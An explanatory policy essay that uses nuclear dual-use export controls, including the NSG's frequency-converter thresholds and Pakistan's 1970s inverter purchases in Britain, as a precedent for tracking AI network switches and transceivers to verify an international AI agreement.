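# Centrifuge frequency converters and nuclear dual-use lists as a precedent for tracking AI network gear

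## Centrifuge parts, AI network gear and the argument from precedent

Nuclear dual-use controls are national rules that require firms to get a government licence to export certain ordinary industrial goods that could also help a foreign buyer make nuclear weapons. These goods include power supplies, high-strength steel, vacuum pumps and machine tools. Factories all over the world buy them, but the builders of a secret uranium enrichment plant would too, so governments have come to treat an odd order as a possible sign of such a plant.

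Some proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI would watch the trade in data-centre equipment in a similar way. If an agreement required its members to declare every large group of linked AI chips, a member that wanted to cheat would have to assemble one in secret. It would need both the chips and the network gear (switches, optical transceivers and cables) that connects them. The reasoning is that if orders for motor power supplies can reveal a hidden enrichment plant, orders for network gear can reveal a hidden AI cluster. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the difficulties that nuclear and AI verification would plausibly share. Baker also expected states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security ranked low among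 their priorities.

### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7 per cent is the lighter isotope, uranium-235, the one that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has around 90 per cent. The same technology can produce both, so an undeclared enrichment plant is alarming whatever its owners say it is for.

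The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. In a gas centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride gas, a compound of uranium and fluorine, flows into a thin-walled cylinder called the rotor, which spins upright in a vacuum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US exports of nuclear equipment, gives the speed of the rotor wall as about 300 metres per second or more. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall slightly harder than the lighter ones, and fixed tubes inside the rotor draw off one stream of gas slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer.

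The gain from one machine is small because the two kinds of molecule differ in weight by less than one per cent. Each machine also handles only a thin flow of gas, so engineers pipe centrifuges together into a cascade. The richer stream moves on to the next stage, the poorer stream goes back to an earlier one, and many machines work side by side at each stage. The NRC describes a plant as having many thousands of centrifuges and kilometres of pipework with thousands of welds, in a repeating layout. The builder therefore needs thousands of each centrifuge component.

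Three of the goods on the control lists are used in both ordinary industry and enrichment. One is the frequency converter (also called a frequency changer or inverter), a power supply that changes the frequency of alternating current. A centrifuge's motor turns in step with its current, so mains electricity, at 50 or 60 cycles a second, would turn it far too slowly. The converter supplies a much higher frequency and holds it steady. Machine shops use the same kind of device to drive the fast spindles of grinding machines.

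Maraging steel is a very strong nickel steel. Spinning at these speeds puts great stress on the rotor wall, so the material has to be strong for its weight or the rotor will tear itself apart. The NRC also lists strong aluminium alloys and fibre composites as rotor materials. Toolmakers buy maraging steel for the dies that shape other metals.

Vacuum pumps remove the air around the rotor, which would otherwise drag on it and heat it. They also clear air and moisture out of the pipework, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with water. Food and drug companies also use vacuum pumps in freeze-drying.

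The NRC acknowledges that many of a centrifuge's stationary parts are fairly easy to make and contain no unusual material, but adds that a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". An order for one converter indicates almost nothing, but an order for several thousand identical ones is suspicious if the buyer has no obvious factory to put them in.

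### The training cluster and its network

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions, in small steps until its output comes close to what the developer wants. The largest models need far too much calculation for one chip, so developers divide the work among accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for this kind of calculation) linked into a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the scale at which an agreement might apply at thousands of AI chips used for several months.

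These chips have to work together. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and uses its own portion of the data to calculate how the model's numbers should change. The accelerators then combine their answers so that every copy starts the next step identical. When a model is too big for one chip's memory, different accelerators hold different pieces of it and pass intermediate results to one another. Both arrangements create heavy traffic between accelerators at every step, and accelerators sit idle whenever that traffic is delayed.

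A switch is a box with many sockets, or ports, that reads the address on each arriving packet of data and sends it out through the right port. No single switch has ports for thousands of accelerators, so engineers arrange switches in layers. In a simplified example, each switch has 64 ports and each accelerator has one network connection. A switch in the lower layer uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the upper layer. With 64 switches in the lower layer and 32 in the upper, the network connects 2,048 accelerators (64 × 32), and all of them can send at full speed at once. This takes 96 switches, 2,048 cables from accelerators to the lower layer and another 2,048 between the layers. A larger network needs a third layer and more switches per accelerator.

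Fast electrical signals fade within a few metres of copper wire, so longer links use glass fibre. Each end of the fibre has an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals into light and back. The example cluster needs 4,096 transceivers, or two per accelerator, if only the links between its two layers are fibre, and 8,192 if every link is. Real designs differ because some accelerators in the same rack connect through short direct links and some developers use less equipment in the upper layer. But in designs of this kind, the amount of network gear grows at least in proportion to the number of chips.

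A cluster, like a cascade, is a large number of identical units that do little useful work until they are connected, and connecting them takes many parts. Cloud companies and telephone operators also buy such parts, including switches and optical transceivers, to carry web pages, video and calls.

### How the two nuclear lists came about

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It forbids its members to supply countries without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing weapons-usable material, unless that material is under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". According to the Zangger Committee, 15 supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971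 and 1974 to agree on what the phrase covered, and the committee grew out of those meetings.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. This taught supplier states that a country could misuse nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes, according to the history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The following year, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London. More governments joined, and in 1978 the group published guidelines with a list of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. It is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.

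The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, though its guidelines remained in place. Its Trigger List covered finished centrifuge rotors but not the industrial goods a country could use to make them. Evidence from the early 1990s showed that a member of the NPT had bought dual-use items that no NSG guideline covered and used them to build Trigger List items. The NSG does not name the country, but it was Iraq, whose secret programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, as Baker recalls, and the inspection system of the time, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

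The NSG responded at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992 by adopting a second set of guidelines, with a Dual-Use List of industrial items that could make a major contribution to a hidden nuclear programme. The list had some 65 entries at first, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The members also agreed to tell one another when they denied a licence for a dual-use item. After such a denial notification, other members are not to approve the same kind of transfer without first consulting the government that refused, which should prevent a buyer from simply trying the next country. In 2004 the NSG added a catch-all control, under which governments should require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

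How governments handle export applications under these rules matters for the comparison with AI. Under the 2019 edition of the dual-use guidelines, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), a government should obtain a statement of what the buyer will do with the goods and where, and an assurance that they will not go into a weapons programme or an unsafeguarded plant. It should then consider whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. A licensing office that does this properly will have a record of who ordered what and for which site.

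Yet the file is meant for deciding on one sale. The NSG has 48 member governments and no permanent secretariat. It takes no joint decisions on licences, and each member applies the guidelines through its own law. The system is also not meant to treat every buyer as a suspect. In a presentation to the NPT review conference in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) said one of its goals was to permit as much legitimate nuclear and dual-use trade as possible. Governments wrote the Dual-Use List so that they could stop sales. The argument about network gear depends on a further use of the records of those sales, which might also reveal a programme nobody knew about.

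### The argument in five premises

The core of nuclear verification offers less of a model here. IAEA inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which, as Baker points out, are relatively rare and emit radiation, so that they are unusually easy to track. Switches and transceivers have no such signature. An argument for tracking them has to draw on the trade in industrial parts, and it needs five premises:

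1. Necessity: a hidden programme cannot do without the part.
2. Separability: a technical description can tell the sensitive part from ordinary goods.
3. Outside supply: the builder must buy from firms that watching governments hear from.
4. Rarity: few innocent buyers place such orders.
5. Pooling: someone joins the reports together in time to act.

According to the argument from precedent, these premises held for centrifuge parts, and watching the trade in those parts exposed hidden enrichment. The premises also hold for AI network gear, so tracking it would reveal hidden clusters.

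If necessity, separability, outside supply or pooling fails, a builder can finish a cluster without anyone receiving a usable warning. If rarity fails, the warnings arrive but can't be distinguished from many others. Each premise also combines a claim about the nuclear record with a claim about a different market several decades later, and evidence about the nuclear record is not evidence about the later market.

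Network gear meets the necessity condition only if nobody could do the training that an agreement restricts without buying noticeable quantities of switches and transceivers. This must hold for awkward designs as well as sensible ones, since a builder might accept a slower network, take equipment out of an existing data centre, or divide the accelerators among many small sites. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers the last possibility, as verifiers have to rule out large, decentralised collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centres. In the nuclear case, the frequency converter is harder to do without than maraging steel, because a builder who cannot get the steel can use another rotor material but still has to drive the motors.

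Separability means that a licensing officer, who can't see the buyer's intentions, can tell controlled equipment from ordinary equipment by the measurable properties on a data sheet. The NSG words the entries of its Dual-Use List narrowly, to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable", and most entries contain a threshold, the technical value above which the control applies. An entry for network gear would need a similar threshold, perhaps a data rate or a number of ports, that covered equipment for connecting AI accelerators but not equipment for web traffic. The threshold would have to keep separating the two as ordinary equipment became faster.

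If a country makes a part at home, it places no foreign order for other governments to notice. Tracking AI network gear through foreign orders therefore requires that the makers of switches and transceivers, or of the components inside them, do business where governments party to the agreement can see their sales. If the suspected country has its own makers, someone outside it would need access to their records. Tracking would also have to account for resale, since a supplier may know only the first buyer.

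Whether an order is rare depends on what other buyers order, so even a strange-looking order is weak evidence if hundreds of lawful buyers place similar ones every month. The premise would hold for network gear if so few lawful buyers ordered cluster-sized quantities that investigators could know them all, or if those buyers' orders were regular enough for an unusual one to stand out. A scheme that recorded every unit from the factory to its final site would rely much less on the premise, because investigators would look for missing units rather than unusual orders.

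The argument from precedent also assumes that institutions can pool sales records. A careful builder splits a large purchase among suppliers in several countries, so each sees only a modest order from a modest company. The NSG has refusal notices and an information-sharing system run by the United States, but a government issues a refusal notice only when it is already suspicious enough to refuse a sale. For network gear, sellers would also have to report approved sales, in a common format, to an office with the authority to add them up across borders and ask questions. That office would have to work quickly. An enrichment plant takes years to build and fill with working machines, but the kind of computing that Baker and colleagues have in mind lasts for months, so a report could arrive too late to stop a training run.

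## How a control list describes a sensitive part

How well a control list separates sensitive goods from ordinary ones depends on how well governments can word its entries. The Dual-Use List's entry for frequency converters separates them fairly well, mainly because its threshold is based on the speed of a centrifuge, which doesn't change with the market.

### The frequency converter entry

Entry 3.A.1 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers frequency changers and generators that can drive a motor and have all of these properties:

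- a multiphase output with a power of 40 volt-amperes or more
- an operating frequency of 600 hertz (cycles a second) or more
- control of that frequency to better than 0.2 per cent

A multiphase supply delivers several alternating currents, each slightly behind the last. In the fixed coils of a motor, these currents create a rotating magnetic field that pulls the moving part round. The list's minimum power is about what an incandescent light bulb draws, so it excludes only very small devices. A higher minimum might also exclude centrifuge converters, because a rotor spinning in a vacuum needs little power to keep going.

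Frequency is the main criterion that distinguishes centrifuge converters from ordinary motor drives. In a simple motor with one pair of magnetic poles, the shaft turns about once for each cycle of the current. Mains electricity at 50 or 60 hertz therefore gives at most 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute, while 600 hertz gives 36,000. A rotor turning 50 times a second would have to be nearly two metres across for its wall to reach the NRC's figure of 300 metres a second. At 600 turns a second, about 16 centimetres is enough. The motors in most fans, lifts and conveyor belts run at mains frequency or not far above it, so the drives that power them fall outside the entry and would be of little use to a centrifuge builder.

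Under the last condition, a converter set to 600 hertz must stay within 1.2 hertz of that frequency. This probably excludes fewer converters than it once did, since modern digital drives commonly hold their frequency much more tightly. Editions of the list from the 1990s also had an upper limit of 2,000 hertz and a test of how clean the output was. The group has since dropped both but kept the 600 hertz threshold.

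Everything under 3.A.1 has some ordinary use, because converters specially made for centrifuges belong on the Trigger List. According to a note to the entry, matching equipment may be sold as a generator, an AC power supply, electronic test equipment or a variable speed drive. The three figures narrow a very large market in motor drives to a much smaller one, and the licensing officer then has to ask about the buyer. This is less separation than the separability premise seems to imply, but it is enough to make licensing workable.

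### Steel, pumps and the choice of what to list

The entry for maraging steel, 2.C.11, covers steel capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C. At that strength, a strip with a cross-section of one square millimetre could hold nearly 200 kilograms. Ordinary structural steel breaks at roughly a quarter of that load. Mills usually deliver maraging steel in a softer state, and the customer hardens it by heating. The words "capable of" include steel that has not yet been hardened, so a seller can't avoid the control by shipping it soft.

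The entry leaves out pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every direction. The list's entries for rotor-forming tools and thin-walled composite tubes cover inside diameters from 75 to 650 millimetres. The shared 75-millimetre limit suggests that the drafters wanted to exempt pieces too small for a rotor. The entry will still cover many toolmakers' orders.

Entry 3.A.8 covers vacuum pumps with an inlet at least 380 millimetres wide, a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres a second and an ultimate vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals, which is less than a seven-millionth of atmospheric pressure. It also specifies how to measure the speed and the vacuum, so that sellers can't choose test conditions that suit them. Few laboratory or freeze-drying pumps come near these figures. But the entry belongs to a chapter on every method of separating uranium, and it doesn't reliably show which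 pumps a centrifuge plant might use.

A companion entry, 3.A.9, covers a type of sealed pump with about a thousandth of that pumping speed, 50 cubic metres an hour. The entry also requires every surface that touches the gas to be made of aluminium, nickel, stainless steel or another listed material. Uranium hexafluoride corrodes many materials, so a small pump's lining can be a better sign than its size of whether it could handle that gas.

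The entry for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers, which some enrichment methods use, separates sensitive equipment from ordinary equipment even more clearly. It starts at an average power of 500 watts but excludes industrial cutting and welding lasers of 1,000 to 5,000 watts, because these produce either a continuous beam or longer pulses. These enrichment methods need short pulses and industrial cutting and welding don't, so the drafters could exempt the industrial lasers even though they are more powerful.

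The group's history, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, explains why the descriptions are so precise. The Trigger List is partly illustrative, and officials ask whether each item was specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The Dual-Use List is definitive, so an item that doesn't fit the wording isn't on it, although catch-all controls may still apply. The two tests, "significant" and "controllable", apply to the Dual-Use List.

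"Significant" is best read alongside the guidelines' aim of covering goods that could make a "major contribution" to a weapons programme or an unsafeguarded plant. To be "controllable", an item must be recognisable to exporters and customs officers, and its suppliers must be few enough, and in cooperative enough countries, for a refusal to make a difference. An enrichment plant needs ordinary electrical cable as much as it needs converters, but licensing the world's trade in cable would be impossible.

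The thresholds above come from the July 2023 text. In April 2026 the IAEA published a new official edition, INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, which combines the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The three main entries appear unchanged. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the European Union's dual-use list, incorporates the group's July 2024 text and records no change to the EU list's entries for frequency converters, nuclear-list maraging steel or vacuum pumps. For 2025 the group reported only a change to turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand.

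### Used goods, built-in parts and locked performance

The Nuclear Suppliers Group put some general rules at the front of its list because thresholds alone would be easy to get round. Every description covers second-hand goods as well as new ones. A listed part inside an unlisted machine is still controlled if it is the "principal element" of the sale and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Officials decide whether it is the principal element by weighing the number of parts, their value and the know-how involved. A converter inside a machine tool is therefore controlled only if it meets both conditions and would meet all three figures once removed.

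Component parts are harder to describe. The guidelines commit each government to do what it can to stop a buyer from importing a listed item in pieces, and to keep looking for a workable definition of a component part. The suppliers still had not agreed on a definition after three decades of drafting.

A manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one converter and sell it in several versions, using software to limit the cheaper ones to a lower frequency. Some manufacturers cap ordinary drives at 599 hertz so that their customers don't need a licence. If the hardware can run at a higher frequency, a short code sent by email can turn an unlisted product into a listed one.

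Entry 3.D.2 controls software and encryption keys specially designed to bring an unlisted converter up to the figures in 3.A.1. Entry 3.D.3 controls software that enhances or releases the performance of converters already on the list. The group wrote a similar pair of entries for high-speed cameras, which can film explosive tests. Each government decides whether a converter whose performance is capped already meets the figures, considering both hardware and software.

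These rules have limits. The list exempts software in the public domain, so it seems not to cover an openly published unlocking program. A buyer may also settle for goods just below a threshold, as Iran has done. A converter that really can't exceed 599 hertz is not much worse than one that runs at 600, but any threshold would have this problem. The threshold is still useful because a builder can't go far below it without making the job much harder.

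National lists also exempt products based on their technical limits, an approach that could suit network gear. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) exempts certain thermal cameras for passenger cars if they work only in the vehicle they were made for and have an active mechanism that disables them on removal. This lets carmakers trade freely in cameras that can't be reused outside the car. The list also exempts cameras in the same class that take no more than nine frames a second, so a maker can keep a product off the list by limiting its frame rate.

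### Three earlier limits on communications equipment

Governments have already tried to specify which communications equipment should be controlled. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its lists restricted fibre-optic telecommunications equipment, partly by data rate. In 1990 the US government blocked a plan for the American telephone company US West to help lay a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union. One concern was that calls on fibre are harder to intercept than calls sent by radio.

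A military command and a civilian telephone service could use the same cable and equipment, and by then Western telephone companies were buying such equipment for everyday calls. CoCom relaxed its telecoms limits in the early 1990s and disbanded in March 1994. That spring the United States lifted its licence requirement for most civilian telecoms equipment going to civilian buyers in Russia and China. The end of the Soviet Union explains much of this loosening, so the episode is weak evidence that data-rate limits can't work. But governments were also restricting equipment that had become standard, which gave exporters a growing reason to object.

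Today's control lists still include a limit on links between computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, maintains a list of dual-use goods that the EU and the UK copy into their own rules. Its entry for computer interconnects, 4A003.g in the European numbering, sounds like a description of an AI cluster's network. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2 gigabytes a second per link in one direction.

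The limit of 2 gigabytes a second is far out of date, however. A byte is eight bits, so the limit equals 16 gigabits a second (Gb/s), and a current 800 Gb/s transceiver is 50 times faster. If speed were the only test, the entry would cover much of the ordinary network gear in data centres.

The entry doesn't cover a standard Ethernet module, because it applies only to equipment specially designed for combining computers, and the module's maker can truthfully reply that it will carry any traffic. A Note also exempts passive connections, the internal wiring of a machine and two kinds of controller that connect a computer to a network. The entry is still in force. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* records that the EU moved the definitions of those two controllers elsewhere in its list, but it records no change to the speed threshold. The entry now relies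 almost entirely on the exemptions, rather than the threshold, to separate sensitive equipment from ordinary equipment.

The most recent attempt was aimed at AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips that both exceeded a set level of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions. The second condition concerned the connections on the chip, whereas switches and transceivers connect servers and racks, but it rested on the similar idea that a chip with slow links should be less useful for training a large model.

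Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, made the A100, which exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks of the rule, it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but 400 GB/s links. It later made the H800, a version of its next chip with slower links. These chips were lawful because the rule covered only chips that met both the performance and interconnect conditions. In October 2023 the department dropped the interconnect condition and relied instead on total processing performance, with a second measure of performance relative to chip area. This change brought the A800 and H800 under control.

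The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers kept the chips calculating while data was still travelling between them. A motor supply that falls well short of the frequency threshold drives a centrifuge poorly, but an H800 was still a very good chip for training AI. Any engineer could verify the number the Commerce Department used, but buyers could do much the same work with chips on either side of it.

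### Drafting an entry for optical transceivers

If governments modeled an entry for AI network gear on the nuclear list, a first draft might cover "optical transceivers with a data rate of 800 Gb/s or more in each direction". This wording is short, anyone can check a module against it using the data sheet, and it leaves out the slower modules in most office networks.

If a control list covers 800 Gb/s transceivers but not 400 Gb/s ones, a buyer could avoid the control by using pairs of the slower modules. The 2,048-accelerator network described earlier has 2,048 links between its two layers of switches, which take 4,096 transceivers. If the buyer replaces each 800 Gb/s link with two 400 Gb/s links, the network needs 8,192 transceivers and twice as many fibres to carry the same amount of data. It doesn't necessarily need more switches, because many switch chips can run twice as many ports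 at half the speed. The buyer does have to pay for the extra parts and power.

Governments could lower the threshold to 400 Gb/s, but the buyer could then use four 200 Gb/s modules, and the entry would also cover an older and much more widespread generation of equipment. This problem hardly arises with frequency converters. Data rates add up when links run side by side, but frequencies don't, so two 300-hertz converters can't run a motor at a speed that requires 600 hertz. Combining two pieces of weak steel doesn't make a strong one either. The vacuum pump entry is mixed, since several small pumps together can match the pumping speed of a large one, but combining them doesn't produce a better vacuum.

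A limit on the total capacity a customer buys would deal with paired modules. It would also change the entry from a description of a part to a running count of purchases, which some office would have to keep across many sellers.

The draft also works poorly for transceiver modules inside a finished rack. Under the nuclear list's rule, officials would ask whether the transceivers were the principal element of the sale. In a rack full of accelerators they usually wouldn't be, since the accelerators account for most of the value. The rack might still need a licence because of its chips. In 2025 the EU added an entry for certain integrated circuits and another for computers that contain them, so a buyer can't avoid the chip control by ordering complete machines.

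An entry for transceivers could be extended in the same way, but governments would then in effect be tracking racks. Some new switches also have their optical parts built in beside the switch chip, so a customs officer would find no separate module. Governments could compromise by adapting the British camera exemption, so that a built-in module would need no separate licence if it stopped working outside its original rack. Many network modules already carry an electronic identity that a switch can read, but today's locks mostly let the switch reject an unfamiliar module. The exemption would require a lock in the module itself, so that it would not work in an unfamiliar switch.

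A software-locked port is easier to handle. Suppose a manufacturer sells a switch with its ports limited to 400 Gb/s, and a paid key raises them to 800. The first draft covers only transceivers, so governments would have to add switches. They could then use the phrase "capable of" from the maraging steel entry, so that the control applies to the rate the hardware can reach. The 2022 US rule similarly covered chips that either had the listed transfer rate or could be programmed to have it. Alternatively, governments could leave the locked switch uncontrolled and control the key, as 3.D.2 does for converters. Ordinary customers would then not need a licence for the switch, but the control would fail if somebody broke the lock or the manufacturer's key leaked.

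A control list entry needs only the words "new or second-hand" to cover used modules, but those words are hard to apply. Data centres replace their network gear every few years, so brokers may resell modules by the thousand, often without the original paperwork. An export entry also has no effect on modules transferred within the buyer's own country.

With these repairs, the entry might read as follows:

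> Optical transceivers, and switches with ports, capable of a data rate of 800 Gb/s or more in each direction, new or second-hand, whether or not software limits them to a lower rate; and software or keys specially designed to raise other equipment to that rate.

This draft is respectable, and most of it comes from the nuclear list. It covers the locked port and the used module, but it covers the rack only in combination with a separate chip control, and it misses the paired modules. It also doesn't distinguish an AI developer from a cloud company that wants the same module for web traffic. The laser drafters could use pulse length to exempt cutting machines. A similar exemption here would require a measurable property of a transceiver that training needs and other heavy traffic doesn't, and speed doesn't qualify because other heavy traffic needs it too.

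### Fixed and moving thresholds

The sensitive use and most ordinary uses have stayed on opposite sides of the 600-hertz threshold for more than 30 years. Centrifuge materials and designs have improved, and list-makers have had to keep up. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official documents, the Zangger Committee expanded its own list in 1984 to reflect a decade of progress in centrifuge enrichment. But the mass difference between the two uranium isotopes is fixed, and no improvement has made it practical to enrich uranium with a slowly turning rotor. Ordinary fans and conveyors still don't need 600 hertz.

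The speed of ordinary data-centre equipment keeps rising. Manufacturers were selling 400 Gb/s transceivers in quantity by about 2020 and 800 Gb/s ones by about 2023, and 1,600 Gb/s modules followed. A control threshold of 800 Gb/s that covers only advanced equipment in one year will cover much ordinary equipment a few years later, as happened with the 2 GB/s limit in 4A003.g.

Governments can revise a control list, and the nuclear suppliers do so regularly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes agreed changes after each annual meeting. According to the NPT Briefing Book, its technical experts can also advise on whether a parameter has become obsolete. A full review between 2010 and 2013 produced 54 amendments to the group's lists. In 2025 the group corrected the turboexpander entry so that its temperatures would match those at which the machines operate. An AI agreement could give a technical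 body the same job, or even tie the threshold to the fastest module on general sale.

Although the group revises its list annually, changes can take years to reach national law. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a change. It sends its combined changes to the IAEA only every three years, and each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the official edition. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that one US rule adopted changes from both the June 2019 and June 2022 meetings, so the earlier changes had waited at least three years. That delay matters little for a steel whose required strength hasn't changed, but it is about the life of a product generation in network gear. A single government can act faster. The United States replaced its interconnect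 limit in a year, although sellers could ship the slower-linked chips in the meantime.

Even if governments promptly raise the threshold to follow the market, the modules that drop off the list can still do what they did before. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on up to 16,000 accelerators with network links of 400 Gb/s. An entry that began at 800 Gb/s would not have covered any of that network, and a hidden developer could build the same one today. If governments instead keep the threshold low enough to cover everything that can support a forbidden training run, the list will cover more ordinary trade every year.

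How bad this is depends on what the agreement restricts. If it restricts only the largest training runs, and those runs need the newest links, a rising threshold might track the danger reasonably well. If it sets a fixed limit on the amount of computing, older gear still matters for as long as it works, because a cheater can make up for slow links with more equipment or more time. In that case, governments could still use an entry for transceivers to define which sales sellers must report, since a reporting rule can be useful even if it covers many harmless sales. But they could not treat an order as suspicious merely because it was above the threshold.

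## When orders for parts revealed a programme: Pakistan and the Khan network

Officials use a control list to decide which sales to examine. To find a secret enrichment plant, they also have to notice when an order doesn't fit the buyer's stated use. A procurement signature is an order, or a pattern of orders, that a hidden programme explains better than the stated use does. The mismatch may be in the technical specification, the quantity, the buyer's line of business or the destination, or it may appear only when someone compares several small purchases.

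Whether an order reveals a weapons programme also depends on what officials already believe about the buyer's country. A request for high-frequency power supplies for motors looks like ordinary trade unless they suspect the customer's government of wanting a bomb. Pakistan's purchases in Britain went from looking ordinary to looking alarming in three years.

### Inverters from Swindon

After India's nuclear test in 1974, American intelligence analysts expected Pakistan to seek its own bomb. They thought it would use plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from spent reactor fuel, and Pakistan was trying to buy such a plant from France. The analysts considered a secret centrifuge programme possible but "highly unlikely" to go ahead without "our getting some indications of it", according to a 1974 estimate discussed in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's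 Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

Pakistan was also pursuing centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen designs in the Netherlands from Urenco, the joint British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He then built a purchasing organisation that looked for parts across Western Europe. One supplier was a factory in Swindon, England, where the American company Emerson Electric made frequency converters, which British officials called inverters.

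The first warning came in October 1975, when the Dutch noted at a meeting of security officials from the Urenco countries that Pakistan had approached Emerson about inverters. Nobody proposed any action beyond what the British nuclear fuel company BNFL had already taken. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) summarises a later letter that explains why. The model was unclassified, so the officials saw no reason to suspect a security breach in Holland. Inverters also had many non-nuclear uses, and nobody then regarded Pakistan as a sensitive country. Nonpro Archive (2021) puts British government files online and says it may use AI tools to write its summaries, so these details are less certain than those in the parliamentary record.

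Each of those reasons was sensible at the time, but there had been a breach in Holland. The National Security Archive notes that the Dutch suspected Khan of spying that same year, and that they may have had the best chance of anyone to stop him. The suspicion and the odd order for parts came within months of each other, but the officials who discussed the order did not connect it with a leak.

The matter became public in July 1978, when Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked about inverters that a German company called TEAM had bought for supply to Pakistan. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not needed a licence at the time of the sale but now did. The exchange is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). The words "specially designed" left a gap, because a seller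 could argue that an inverter with many industrial uses was not specially designed for centrifuges. Members of Parliament don't normally see export orders, so somebody who knew about this one had presumably told Allaun.

A second order was already under way. Nonpro Archive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters whose specifications suggested a nuclear use. The order came through Weargate, a Swansea firm that a minister later confirmed was not a manufacturing company (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1979 vol 969 cc258-9W*, 1979). The specifications, the intermediary and the destination were the warning signs. The number of inverters would not have alarmed anyone, because one large inverter can drive many centrifuge motors, so a plant needs far fewer inverters than centrifuges.

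Some officials doubted that a ban would achieve much. According to Nonpro Archive's *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), the objections in one letter were that several countries made inverters, that refusing Pakistan might only delay it, and that British firms would have to break contracts. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) reports that Pakistan also had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough design information for an ordinary electronics manufacturer to copy them.

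The British government decided to act anyway because of the orders. In an assessment shared with Washington, it argued that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases of "inverters of certain specifications" pointed to a centrifuge plant for weapons-grade uranium, outside international safeguards. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes the assessment and the diplomacy that followed. From 9 November 1978, exporters needed a licence for multiphase inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, the first version of the frequency threshold that the Dual-Use List still uses.

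By then Emerson had already shipped some of the equipment to Pakistan, from Tilbury in August 1978. The government described the shipment as a common industrial power supply with no connection to the contract in question, according to Nonpro Archive's *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023). Allaun later said that the equipment had proved relevant to the weapons programme. The trade minister in the next government answered that he could not account for a decision by his predecessors, as Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979) records. Two days later, Allaun said in a question recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) that a third of the total order had been shipped before the stop, and that the rest was finished and still in the factory.

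Britain also asked other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to take similar steps. The United States supported the request by sending a demarche (a formal diplomatic request) to 12 governments. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted a bomb and called his country's controls more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. The British suspected that Sweden would want more specific information before it extended its controls. Washington held off approaching Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, partly because it feared they would tell Pakistan, and Britain chose not to approach the Soviet Union.

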